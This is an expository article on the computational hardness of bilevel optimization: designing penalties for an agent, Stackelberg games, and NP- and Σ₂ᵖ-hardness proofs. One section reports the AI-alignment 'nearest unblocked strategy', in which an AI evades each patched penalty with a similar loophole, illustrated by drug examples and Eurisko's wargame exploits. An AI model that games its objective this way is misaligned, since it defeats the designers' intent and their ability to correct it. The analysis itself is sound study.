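# The computational hardness of designing rewards and penalties for an optimizing agent

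## The design problem and what it means for it to be hard

In many problems, one party sets the terms and a second party then does as well for itself as those terms allow. For example, a government sets taxes and citizens arrange their affairs around them, or an employer announces a bonus scheme and the staff work to it. The party who moves first is the designer (the "leader" in much of the mathematical literature), and the party who reacts is the agent, or "follower". The designer cares about what the agent does but controls only the terms, so to judge any set of terms she has to work out the agent's best response, a choice that maximizes the agent's own objective under those terms. An optimization problem that contains another one in this way is called a bilevel program. Schmidt (2026) introduces the subject through pricing, where a seller looks for the price that brings in the most revenue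 while anticipating the buyer's optimal reaction. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved many results about how much computation it takes to find the best terms, including discouraging ones for some versions of the problem.

Salas (2024), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, traces bilevel problems to 1934, when the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg altered Cournot's model of two firms that sell the same good. In Cournot's model, each firm picks its output given the other's. Stackelberg let one firm, the leader, know in advance how the other, the follower, would best respond, and plan around it. Suppose the price starts 12 above unit cost and falls by 1 with every unit sold. Then each Cournot firm produces 4 and earns 16, whereas Stackelberg's leader produces 6 and earns 18, and the follower produces 3 and earns 9. The leader's problem is easy here because the follower's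 best response is a simple formula, which the leader can substitute into its own profit and then maximize that profit with one line of calculus. So having two levels does not by itself make a problem hard.

### The general form and a three-option example

Write r(y) for the reward that the agent gets from an option y, p(y) for the penalty that the designer attaches to it, and U(y) for what the option is worth to the designer. Her problem is then:

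> choose p to maximize U(y\*), where y\* maximizes r(y) − p(y).

A negative penalty is a bonus, so the form also covers rewards. Usually the designer must also either subtract a modification cost for p from U or keep p within a budget. Without either restraint, the problem is often trivial, because she could put a prohibitive penalty on every option except the one she prefers.

Suppose the agent is a support worker who earns one credit for every ticket closed. The agent can close 10 tickets an hour by not reading them (option A), 9 by sending everyone a stock reply (option B), or 8 by solving the customers' problems (option C). The credit is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. The designer accepts only C, so U is 1 for C and 0 for A and B. Without a penalty, the agent picks A. The designer notices and puts a penalty of 3 on A, which now nets 7, so the agent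 moves to B.

The agent has no reason to prefer A to C once 10 − p(A) is at most 8, and no reason to prefer B to C once 9 − p(B) is at most 8. The smallest penalties that secure C are therefore 2 on A and 1 on B. They total 3, the same amount the designer used before, when she put all of it on A and gained nothing.

| Penalty on A | Penalty on B | Net reward of A, B, C | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
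| 0 | 0 | 10, 9, 8 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 7, 9, 8 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 8, 8, 8 | a three-way tie |
| 2.01 | 1.01 | 7.99, 7.99, 8 | C |

The recipe works for a list of any length, provided that the designer has the list and can penalize each entry separately. The designer can use a spreadsheet to find the acceptable option with the highest reward and give each unacceptable option that has a higher reward a penalty equal to the difference.

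### Ties, and the optimistic and pessimistic versions

The third row of the table needs more care. Suppose the designer keeps the penalty on B at 2, so that B nets 7 and the agent won't choose it, and slowly raises the penalty on A from zero. At 1.99 the agent still picks A, and the designer gets 0. At 2.01 it picks C, and she gets 1. The agent's net reward falls only from 8.01 to 8, while the designer's result rises from 0 to 1. Everywhere else, small changes in the penalty on A don't affect her result.

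At a penalty of exactly 2 the agent is indifferent, and the general form above does not determine what it chooses. In the optimistic version of the problem, an agent with several best responses picks the one best for the designer, so penalties of 2 and 1 secure C with a total penalty of 3. In the pessimistic version, the agent picks the one worst for the designer, so 2 and 1 fail. Any pair with the first penalty above 2 and the second above 1 succeeds, so the designer can get as close to a total of 3 as she likes but never reach it, and no optimal pair exists. Salas gives a small example with the same defect. The leader picks a number x to minimize |x| + y, and the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimize −xy. The follower picks 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive, and is indifferent when x = 0. In the optimistic version, the leader picks x = 0 and gets a value of 0. In the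 pessimistic version, x = 0 gives her a value of 1, so she does better with x slightly below zero. The closer x is to zero the better, so she has no best choice.

Optimization leads to such ties because the smallest penalty that changes an agent's choice is the one that just makes it indifferent. Game theorists call the two conventions the strong and the weak Stackelberg equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates them with a game in which the leader's best commitment leaves the follower exactly indifferent. That commitment is worth 3.5 to the leader if the follower breaks the tie in her favor and 1.5 if not.

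In the ticket example, a small safety margin on each penalty, say 0.01, breaks the tie and adds only 0.02 to the total penalty. But no margin can break a tie between two options that earn the agent the same reward if every available penalty falls on both equally. The optimistic and pessimistic versions can then have very different answers.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The move from A to B is an example of a pattern known in AI safety as the nearest unblocked strategy. An article of that name on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, describes the pattern as a loop. An AI settles on an optimum X that its programmers dislike, and they add a penalty term that covers X, which works for a while. Then the AI becomes more capable, gains new options, and settles on an X′ that resembles X but just escapes the penalty. In the article's example, an AI with the goal of human happiness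 plans to administer heroin. The programmers put a penalty of 100 on that, so the AI plans to administer cocaine instead. When they penalize all the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. After further patches, it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then running an advertising campaign to get people to take it voluntarily.

Arbital lists preconditions for the loop. The agent must be searching for whatever satisfies its criterion, so that when one option is blocked it can still find a similar one. The domain must be so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the neighbors of X, which is not true of tic-tac-toe. And the designer must lack an exact statement of what she values. Chess programmers have an exact definition of a won game, so they do not have to keep patching the program's idea of winning. The ticket example meets only the condition about search.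 It has three options and the designer knows which one is acceptable, so the patching stops after two patches. In that example, B is next in the agent's ranking but need not resemble the option just blocked, whereas according to Arbital, the next option in a rich domain will tend to resemble it closely.

Arbital's evidence is mostly about people and firms who obey the letter of a new law while evading its spirit, which the article itself calls a poor analogy for an algorithm. A comment on the post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an example involving a computer program. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament. One design used warships as fuel tenders so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones from the rear. The tournament directors changed the rules for 1982 to slow this exchange. By Lenat's account,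 the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One was that a damaged ship could sink itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility. This is a single anecdote from the program's own author, but it fits the loop Arbital describes.

A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that the loop is worth worrying about. He says that nobody sensible would build a system to maximize X minus an ad hoc penalty, because that "looks totally doomed", and that the argument is a case against explicit goals of any kind. Someone answers that advanced agents will probably end up maximizing something over a rich space whatever their builders intended, and the two do not resolve the disagreement. If the commenter is right, the formula above describes few of the AI systems that people will build, though it would still describe tolls, taxes and bonus schemes.

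Arbital's designer has difficulty because she does not know the agent's options. In complexity theory, the designer has a complete and correct description of the agent, its options and its rewards, but still has to compute the best penalties.

### Short descriptions with very many options

A complete description of a problem can be short even when there are too many options to list. The standard example is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts repeatedly. Garrido-Merchán defines an MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a probability distribution over starting states. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. In his smallest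 example, the states are the left, middle and right cells of a corridor. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place, entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to go right everywhere, which gives an expected discounted reward of about 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the left one.

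An MDP with 50 states and two actions has 2⁵⁰ policies that fix one action per state, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and each is an option y in the design problem. If the designer attaches penalties to actions in states, she has only 100 numbers to set, and each affects every policy that takes the given action in the given state, which is half of all these policies. A penalty aimed at a bad policy therefore also falls on good policies that share a step with it. The recipe from the ticket example does not work here because it needs a separate penalty for each option.

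### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the input size n, the number of characters needed to write the problem down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of n. For an input of 1,000 characters, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer.

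The classes consist of yes-or-no questions, so we replace the problem of finding the best penalties with its decision version: is there a penalty scheme within the budget that gives the designer at least t? Anyone who could quickly find the best scheme and its value could quickly answer this question by comparing that value with t, so if the decision version is hard, the design problem is too.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a yes answer can be checked in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. For the design question, the natural evidence is a penalty scheme, which one checks by computing the agent's best response and the designer's resulting payoff. When the agent faces an MDP, this check is fast because linear programming solves MDPs in polynomial time, even with a quadrillion policies. The design question for an MDP is therefore in NP, at least if the designer's objective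 can also be evaluated in polynomial time. Being able to check a scheme quickly does not imply being able to find one quickly.

Proofs of hardness work by reduction. A reduction from problem K to problem L is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of K into an instance of L with the same answer. A fast algorithm for L would then give a fast algorithm for K, so if K is hard, L is at least as hard. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Thousands of problems, including the traveling salesman problem, are NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all of them.

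Some NP-hard problems are hard only because the numbers in them can be huge. In the knapsack problem, one chooses the most valuable set of items whose total weight fits a bag's capacity. A textbook algorithm solves it in about as many steps as the number of items times the capacity. This is practical when the capacity is 500 but not when it is a 30-digit number, even though 30 digits add little to the length of the input. A problem is strongly NP-hard if it stays NP-hard even when all its numbers are bounded by a polynomial in the input size. If a design problem is strongly NP-hard in this sense, keeping the rewards and penalties small does not make it easier.

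Checking a penalty scheme becomes harder when the agent's own problem is NP-hard, because the check then involves solving a hard problem. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne, Johannes and colleagues, 2026) uses a game on a graph as its model case. Bob wants to find a clique of size t, meaning t vertices that are all joined to one another. Before he looks, Alice may delete up to Γ vertices from a given set. Deleting a vertex is equivalent to attaching a penalty so large that Bob will never choose it. Alice can win if there is a permitted deletion that removes at least one vertex from every clique of size t. To confirm that her deletion works, a referee would still have to rule out any remaining clique of that size.

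Questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, a quickly checkable condition holds?" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. Dagstuhl's *Optimization at the Second Level* gives the example of whether taxes can be set so that all possible behaviors of the citizens give a reasonable result. This condition is slightly too strong, since a designer need only consider behavior that is optimal for the citizens, but the design problem still fits the form. In the optimistic version, the question is whether there exist a penalty scheme p and an option y with U(y) ≥ t such that, for every option z, the agent nets no more from z than from y. The pessimistic version also requires that every z which nets the same as y has U(z) ≥ t.

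Σ₂ᵖ contains NP, and almost all complexity theorists believe that it is strictly larger. If they are right, a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem (one of the hardest in the class) cannot be rewritten as an integer program of reasonable size, and the commercial solvers that cope well with many NP-complete problems do not apply to it directly. In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) proved that the decision version of bilevel programming is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for programs built from polynomials, even without whole-number variables. Longer alternations of "there is" and "for every" give higher levels of the hierarchy, all of which lie inside PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with polynomial memory and no time limit. When two players alternate for a number of rounds that grows with the input, as in the longer games that Grüne and colleagues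 study, deciding who wins is typically PSPACE-complete.

A designer might settle for less than the best scheme. A hardness-of-approximation result shows that even finding a scheme within some factor of the optimum, such as half, is NP-hard. The usual proof is a reduction that creates a gap. It turns every yes-instance of a known NP-hard problem into a design problem with an optimum of at least 1, and every no-instance into one with an optimum below ½. A method that always found a scheme worth at least half the optimum would tell the two cases apart and so solve the known problem. Jumps like the one in the ticket example help create such gaps, because there a scheme that is slightly too weak gets the designer nothing.

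All of these results concern the worst case. NP-hardness rules out an algorithm that is both exact and fast on every instance, but some algorithm could still be fast on most instances, or on all the instances that anybody cares about. Its relevance to the design of AI systems therefore needs a separate argument. NP-hardness is also a property of infinite families of problems, so a single problem of fixed size, such as the choice among A, B and C, cannot be NP-hard. The results also rest on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP. For Σ₂ᵖ the corresponding assumption is that NP differs from Σ₂ᵖ, which is stronger. If P equaled NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P, but as far as anyone knows, P could differ from NP while NP and Σ₂ᵖ were the same class.

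## Why bilevel linear programs are NP-hard

A linear program asks for the smallest or largest value of a linear function under linear constraints, and polynomial-time algorithms for it have existed since 1979. A bilevel linear program puts one linear program inside another:

> choose x to minimize c·x + d·y, subject to Ax + By ≤ a,
> where y maximizes f·y, subject to Gx + Hy ≤ h.

The leader chooses the list of numbers x, the follower responds with the list y, and every other letter is a known coefficient or set of coefficients. Each level is easy to solve on its own, but the combined problem is NP-hard.

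In this form, x appears in the follower's constraints but not in its objective f·y, so the leader changes which choices are available to the follower but not how they are rewarded. A manager who sets quotas does this. Setting bonuses would instead change the follower's objective, as in the pricing variant, which is also NP-hard. A leader's constraint that includes y is called a coupling constraint. The follower ignores it, so the leader must choose x such that the follower's best response satisfies it.

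### A follower that penalizes fractions

The hardness proof needs only a very small follower problem. Let the leader choose a number x between 0 and 1, and let the follower make y as large as possible subject to y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. The follower then chooses y = min(x, 1 − x), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and rises to ½ in the middle. A leader who wants y to be small therefore pushes x to 0 or 1, even though no constraint requires x to be a whole number. Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, credits this gadget to a 1997 paper by Audet, Hansen, Jaumard and Savard. With one copy of the gadget for each variable, a leader can express any linear problem in yes-or-no variables, and many such problems are NP-hard.

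Subset sum is one of them. Given some whole numbers and a target, it asks whether some of the numbers add up to exactly the target. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target t. The leader chooses x₁, x₂ and x₃ between 0 and 1 with

> 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃ = t,

and minimizes y₁ + y₂ + y₃. The follower maximizes the same sum, subject to yᵢ ≤ xᵢ and yᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ for each i.

For t = 8, the leader sets x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, because 3 + 5 = 8. All three of the follower's numbers are then 0, which is the best possible outcome for the leader.

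When t = 9, no subset of the items has total weight t, so at least one xᵢ must be a fraction. The leader's cost is the sum of the terms min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ). This function is concave, so it takes its smallest value on the flat-sided feasible region at a corner, where at most one xᵢ is a fraction. The item with the fractional xᵢ must contribute a whole number to the total, since the target and all the other contributions are whole. If that item weighs 7, its xᵢ is a multiple of 1/7 and adds at least 1/7 to the cost. An item of weight 5 or 3 would add at least 1/5 or 1/3. The minimum cost is therefore 1/7, which the leader can reach by taking 3, 5 and a seventh of 7, or 3 and six sevenths of 7.

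The same construction works for any list of numbers. The optimum is 0 if some subset sums to the target. Otherwise, it is at least 1 divided by the largest number on the list. This is a reduction from subset sum, so bilevel linear programming is NP-hard. The follower's best response is always unique here, so the proof applies to both the optimistic and pessimistic versions.

### Total opposition, and why matrix games escape

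In the subset-sum program, the follower maximizes exactly what the leader minimizes. Bilevel problems of this kind, called min-max problems, are NP-hard even without subtler differences between the two parties' goals. This may seem odd, because the players in a two-person zero-sum game also have directly opposed goals, and linear programming solves such games quickly when they are given as a payoff matrix.

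Matching pennies shows the difference. The leader shows heads with probability x, and the follower, who knows x but not the outcome, guesses heads or tails and wins 1 if the guess is right. Guessing heads wins x on average and guessing tails wins 1 − x, so the follower gets max(x, 1 − x). The leader minimizes this by picking x = ½, which she can find with a linear program: minimize v subject to v ≥ x and v ≥ 1 − x. A larger matrix game works the same way, with one constraint for each of the follower's options.

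In the gadget, the follower gets min(x, 1 − x) rather than max(x, 1 − x). The graph of max(x, 1 − x) is a valley with its lowest point at ½, while the graph of min(x, 1 − x) is a hill with a low point at each end. With a hundred copies, each with its own variable, the max version still has a single lowest point, and a leader who always moves downhill will reach it. The min version has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, and each is a local minimum, where every small step leads uphill, unless a further constraint cuts it off.

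The follower's optimal value switches from convex to concave because the leader in the gadget changes the follower's options, while the leader in a matrix game changes only their payoffs. With fixed options, the optimal value is the maximum of several linear functions of the leader's choice x, which is convex. In the gadget, if y is possible under x and y′ is possible under x′, then the average of y and y′ is possible under the average of x and x′. The follower therefore gets at least as much at the average of x and x′ as it gets on average at the two separate points, so its optimal value is a concave function of x. Minimizing a concave function generally requires the leader to search over corners.

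Poss, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming*, find the same dividing line in robust optimization, where a planner chooses x and an adversary then picks the worst case u. When both choose from polyhedra (regions with flat sides) and the adversary's polyhedron does not depend on x, the problem is in P. When the adversary's polyhedron depends on x, the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Their model is more general than a bilevel linear program because x can multiply the adversary's variables, which is why the problem is hard for a class that is probably larger than NP.

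### Hardness with small numbers

*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) credits the first hardness proof to Robert Jeroslow's *The polynomial hierarchy and a simple model for competitive analysis* (1985). Ben-Ayed and Blair gave another proof in *Computational Difficulties of Bilevel Linear Programming* (1990). They also used small examples to show that two published algorithms for the problem could miss the optimum, and concluded that the algorithms were only heuristics.

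Subset sum, like the knapsack problem, is easy when its numbers are small, so the subset-sum proof gives no reason to expect bilevel programs with modest coefficients to be hard. The optimal values of yes-instances and no-instances can also be very close. If the largest item is a 30-digit number, a no-instance may have an optimum of about 10⁻³⁰ instead of 0, a difference that wouldn't matter to a leader in practice.

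Hansen, Jaumard and Savard removed the first limitation in *New branch-and-bound rules for linear bilevel programming* (1992), where they proved that the min-max case is strongly NP-hard. The gadget gives a short proof of this too, and it deals with the second limitation at the same time. Start from 3-SAT, the problem of making a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" all true at once, where each clause involves three different variables. Drop the subset-sum equation and give the leader one constraint for each clause, in this case

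> x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) ≥ 1.

The follower and the two objectives stay as they were. If some assignment makes every clause true, the leader copies it and gets 0.

Suppose that no assignment satisfies every clause. Take any x that satisfies the leader's constraints, and round every xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded assignment makes some clause false, so all three of that clause's terms were rounded down to 0. Each term was therefore at most ½ before rounding, so the leader's cost for its variable equals the term's original value. The clause's constraint requires these three values to add up to at least 1, so the leader's total cost is at least 1.

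The optimum is therefore 0 for a yes-instance and at least 1 for a no-instance, and no coefficient in the program is large. This gap makes it NP-hard even to compute the optimum to within 0.4.

### Why the problem is no harder than NP

To show that the problem is in NP, we need short evidence for every yes-answer. The leader's choice x is quick to check, but it consists of real numbers, and it isn't obvious that a good x can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Practitioners had long been rewriting bilevel linear programs as integer programs, which assumes something similar. Xiaotie Deng claimed a slightly weaker result in 1998, but Buchheim notes that he cited only an untitled, unpublished manuscript for it. Nearly four decades after Jeroslow's paper, Buchheim published the first rigorous proof he knew of that the problem is in NP.

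The argument rests on the shape of the set of pairs (x, y) in which y is a best response to x. By the theory of linear programming, a permitted y is optimal for the follower exactly when each of the follower's constraints can be given a nonnegative multiplier so that the multipliers balance the follower's objective and every constraint with a positive multiplier is tight, meaning that it holds with equality. The balance condition does not involve x, so one can fix a list of constraints that are to be tight and check, for all x at once, whether suitable multipliers exist. If they do, the remaining conditions on x and y are linear, and the pairs that meet them form a polyhedron. The whole set of pairs is the union of these polyhedra, one for each list that has suitable multipliers.

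On each polyhedron, the leader faces an ordinary linear program, and any linear program that has an optimal solution has one that can be written with polynomially many digits. A certificate for a yes-answer is therefore a list of the tight constraints that identify the right polyhedron. The verifier solves one linear program and compares the result with the threshold.

For each item in the subset-sum example, yᵢ ≤ xᵢ is tight if the item is less than half included, and yᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ is tight if it is more than half included. Three items therefore give eight polyhedra, and the table lists the leader's best value on each.

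| Items at least half included | Their sum | Best value for target 8 | Best value for target 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | 3 | 4/5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3/7 | 2/3 |
| 7 | 7 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 0 | 1/7 |
| 3 and 7 | 10 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| 5 and 7 | 12 | 3/5 | 3/7 |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 15 | 4/3 | 1 |

Each row is quick to compute, but a hundred items give about 10³⁰ rows. Buchheim attributes the hardness to this number of possibilities. His certificate is a basis, a choice of follower variables that determines a corner of the follower's region. He observes that it's easy to find an optimal basis for a given x but hard to tell whether any of the exponentially many bases suits the leader. The pessimistic version is also in NP, but verifying a solution takes more evidence because every best response has to satisfy the leader. With k coupling constraints, Buchheim's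 certificate for this version contains 1 + 2k additional bases.

Continuous bilevel linear programs are therefore NP-complete, one level below the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems that arise when, for example, the follower must choose whole numbers. The difference comes from the multipliers, which are short proofs that the follower cannot do better.

### Settling for a local optimum

A leader who can't find the best x might accept one that no small change improves. *On the Complexity of Finding Locally Optimal Solutions in Bilevel Linear Optimization* (Prokopyev and Ralphs, 2024) illustrates this with the gadget. Suppose the leader maximizes x − 1.5y, where y = min(x, 1 − x). At x = 0 she gets 0, and a small increase in x lowers her result by half the size of the increase. Her result is negative for every x between 0 and 0.6 but reaches 1 at x = 1, so x = 0 is a poor local optimum.

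Even finding a local optimum is NP-hard in general. Vicente, Savard and Júdice proved in *Descent approaches for quadratic bilevel programming* (1994) that it is NP-hard to recognize whether a given point is a local optimum, but this left open the possibility that some local optimum is always easy to find. Prokopyev and Ralphs ruled that out by building a bilevel program from a graph and a number r, in which the follower again computes the smaller of two numbers for each vertex. If every set of more than r vertices contains two joined by an edge, the program's only local optimum is the point where all variables are zero. Otherwise, that point is not a local optimum, and every local optimum is far from it. Knowing the approximate location of one local optimum is therefore enough to tell which case holds, which is an NP-hard problem. This is true even if the error in the location is as large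 as any fixed multiple of the number of variables.

### A leader with a single dial

All these constructions give the leader many variables, but Sugishita and Carvalho proved that the problem stays NP-complete when the leader has only one, even with no constraints on the leader's side and every variable between 0 and 1.

In Sugishita and Carvalho's construction, the leader chooses a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the follower decodes it into a truth assignment. When θ is written in base 3, each digit after the point gives the value of one variable, with 2 for true and 0 for false. For example, the assignment true, false, true becomes 0.202 in base 3, which is 2/3 + 0/9 + 2/27 = 20/27.

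To read the first digit, the follower computes a number w₁ that is 0 when θ is at most 1/3, 1 when θ is at least 2/3, and between 0 and 1 when θ is in the middle third. It then multiplies θ by 3, subtracts the first digit, and repeats the process on the remainder. For θ = 20/27, the first digit is 2, so w₁ = 1, and the remainder is 3 × 20/27 − 2 = 2/9. This is below 1/3, so w₂ = 0, and the next remainder is 3 × 2/9 = 2/3, so w₃ = 1. The construction needs the middle third because the follower's response varies continuously with θ and cannot jump from 0 to 1, and base 2 would leave no room for it.

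A follower that solves a linear program can do all of this if it pursues its goals in the right order. It first minimizes a sum of variables for the first digit, then the corresponding sum for the second digit, and so on. Sugishita and Carvalho combine these goals into a single objective by giving each a far larger weight than the next. The weights are enormous but have only polynomially many digits, and they can be replaced by extra variables, each constrained to be half the previous one. Further linear constraints then compute the truth value z of a logical formula from the digits. For example, they compute "x₁ or x₂" as a number that is at least x₁, at least x₂ and at most x₁ + x₂. The leader's payoff is z, minus a heavy penalty if any digit is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Her optimum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if not, so approximation is hard in this case too.

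Plotting does not help because the graph has too much detail. With 100 logical variables, a single satisfying assignment occupies an interval of θ that is 3⁻¹⁰⁰ wide, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

The penalty in this proof replaces a coupling constraint, and Sugishita and Carvalho found that an earlier theorem about such replacements lacks a necessary assumption. In their counterexample, the leader minimizes u and the follower picks the smallest v that is at least −1 and at least u. The leader's coupling constraint is v ≥ 0, so her best choice is u = 0. If a penalty of M for each unit by which v falls below 0 replaces this constraint, the leader can lower u without limit while v stays at −1. The total penalty never exceeds M, so no finite M restores the original solution. The replacement works if the penalized problem is bounded and M is large enough. In this proof, all variables lie between 0 and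 1, so the penalized problem is bounded.

Ketkov and Prokopyev (2025), in *A Note on the Complexity of Bilevel Linear Programs in Fixed Dimensions*, point to an earlier result with the same consequence for the optimistic version. In *The simplex algorithm is NP-mighty* (2018), Disser and Skutella showed that when goods flow through a network at the lowest total cost, it is NP-hard to tell whether the flow uses a given link for any total amount of goods. A leader who controls only that total and wants to maximize the flow on the link faces a bilevel linear program in which the leader has one variable. This follower is far more natural than one that decodes base-3 digits, so the hardness is harder to dismiss as an artifact of a contrived agent.

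When the leader sets only one parameter, θ, a local optimum is easy to find. Her result, as a function of θ, is a continuous line made of straight segments, and the kinks between them lie at fractions with a bounded number of digits. Sugishita and Carvalho's algorithm bisects the interval. For a leader who minimizes, it computes the slope on either side of the midpoint, keeps the half toward which her result improves, and repeats. Once the interval is too short to contain two kinks, the algorithm computes the one that is left. The number of rounds grows only polynomially, even though the line can have exponentially many segments. But checking whether a given point is the global optimum is coNP-complete, which means that a short proof exists whenever it is not, but probably not always when it is. The leader can therefore find a local optimum and still have no practical way to learn whether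 a much better setting exists.

### Simple followers

Restricting the follower works much better. Deng showed in 1998 that the optimistic version can be solved in polynomial time if the number of follower variables is fixed, and Ketkov and Prokopyev settled the remaining cases. In their results, "few" means at most a constant, such as three, while everything else may grow.

| What there are few of | Optimistic version | Pessimistic version | Min-max |
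|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's variables, or leader's constraints | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Follower's variables | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Follower's constraints | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

The polynomial entries for the optimistic version come from the union of polyhedra. A follower with few variables or few constraints has only polynomially many patterns of optimal response, so the leader can solve one linear program for each pattern and keep the best result. With 100 variables and 3 constraints, Ketkov and Prokopyev's bound gives at most 176,851 linear programs, which a computer can handle. The same method worked for the support worker with three options. It works however many numbers the leader sets, because the number of linear programs depends on how many different ways the follower might respond. A leader who sets one number can face more possible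 responses than a leader who sets thousands.

The NP-hard entry in the middle row corrects Deng's claim that his result also covered the pessimistic version. In Ketkov and Prokopyev's counterexample, the follower has six variables and no preferences, so every permitted response is a best response. The leader has many coupling constraints, and under the pessimistic rule each must hold for all of these responses. The k-th constraint does so only if xₖ is 0 or 1, so the leader again faces whole-number choices. The optimistic version of the same program is easy. If there are also few coupling constraints, the pessimistic version becomes polynomial again, so the hardness here comes from the number of constraints that must hold for every response of an indifferent follower.

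The first row also shows that hardness depends on how the leader's and follower's objectives relate. For the min-max column, where the objectives are directly opposed, Ketkov and Prokopyev assume that there are no coupling constraints, so the leader minimizes a concave function over a region of her own. She can find the minimum by checking the region's corners, which are few if she has few variables or few constraints. With a single variable, she only has to compare the two ends of its range. If the leader and the follower instead want the same thing from y, she can solve one linear program for x and y together, however large the problem is, because the follower would have picked such a y anyway. Sugishita and Carvalho's hard instances, in which the leader has a single variable, lie between these two cases. Their follower's objective neither matches the leader's nor directly opposes it, like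 that of the support worker who is paid per closed ticket.

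## Agents whose own problem is hard

Many agents make indivisible choices. A courier company either drives down a road or avoids it, and a burglar either takes an item or leaves it. Their problems are integer programs, which are NP-hard in general. Multipliers can certify that a linear follower's choice is optimal, but nobody knows a certificate of reasonable size for integer programs in general. A designer can propose road closures and predict the couriers' rounds, but she has no quick general way to check that the company wouldn't prefer other rounds.

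The natural class for the design question is therefore Σ₂ᵖ, and a reduction from a problem in logic shows that the question is at least as hard as every other problem in that class.

### From a logical formula to a min-max program

Suppose the leader sets some of the variables in a logical formula and the follower, who wants the formula to be true, then sets the rest. Can the leader make it false whatever the follower does? This question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In a small example, the leader sets s₁ and s₂, the follower sets t, and the formula is "(s₁ or t) and (s₂ or not t)". In *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, Sugishita and Carvalho (2026) turn such formulas into programs of the following kind, where every variable is 0 or 1:

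> choose s₁ and s₂ to minimize v,
> where t and v maximize v, subject to s₁ + t ≥ v and s₂ + (1 − t) ≥ v.

The follower can reach v = 1 only if each clause contains a true term.

| Leader's s₁, s₂ | Follower's best t | Resulting v |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The leader picks 0, 0, because t would then have to be true and false at once. If the second clause were "(s₂ or t)" instead, the follower would pick t = 1 whatever the leader picked.

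The whole-number requirement on the follower is essential. If the follower could use fractions, it would set all its variables to ½, which satisfies the inequality for any clause containing two of them, whatever the leader has done.

Robert Jeroslow used a similar argument in 1985 to prove that bilevel linear programs with yes-or-no variables are Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They remain Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the two players' goals are directly opposed, there are no coupling constraints, and every number in the input is −1, 0 or 1, so the hardness does not depend on large numbers.

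### Whole numbers of any size

Jeroslow's hardness proof carries over to variables that can be any whole number, but for 40 years nobody had shown that this more general problem is still in Σ₂ᵖ. Sugishita and Carvalho proved it in July 2026. Their procedure guesses x and y, checks the constraints, and then uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers NP questions in one step, to check whether the follower has a better reply than y. This puts the problem in Σ₂ᵖ only if the guess is short, and a whole number could in principle need far too many digits, unlike a yes-or-no variable, which takes one.

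To rule this out, Sugishita and Carvalho first rewrite the program so that all variables are nonnegative and the constraints are equations. By a known theorem, there is then a finite list of moves, each with few digits, such that a permitted y is optimal exactly when every move on the list would make some variable negative. If one fixes which variable each move makes negative, the remaining conditions on x and y are linear. There may be exponentially many of these conditions, but they have few variables and short coefficients, which guarantees a short optimal solution. Buchheim's proof for linear followers also divides the best responses into polyhedra, but it uses tight constraints instead of moves.

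The table gives their main results for the optimistic version, and the continuous case for comparison. "Fixed" means the number stays below a constant while the rest of the problem grows.

| What is fixed | Whole numbers | Yes-or-no variables | Continuous variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Number of leader's variables | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
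| Number of follower's variables | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Number of both players' variables | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

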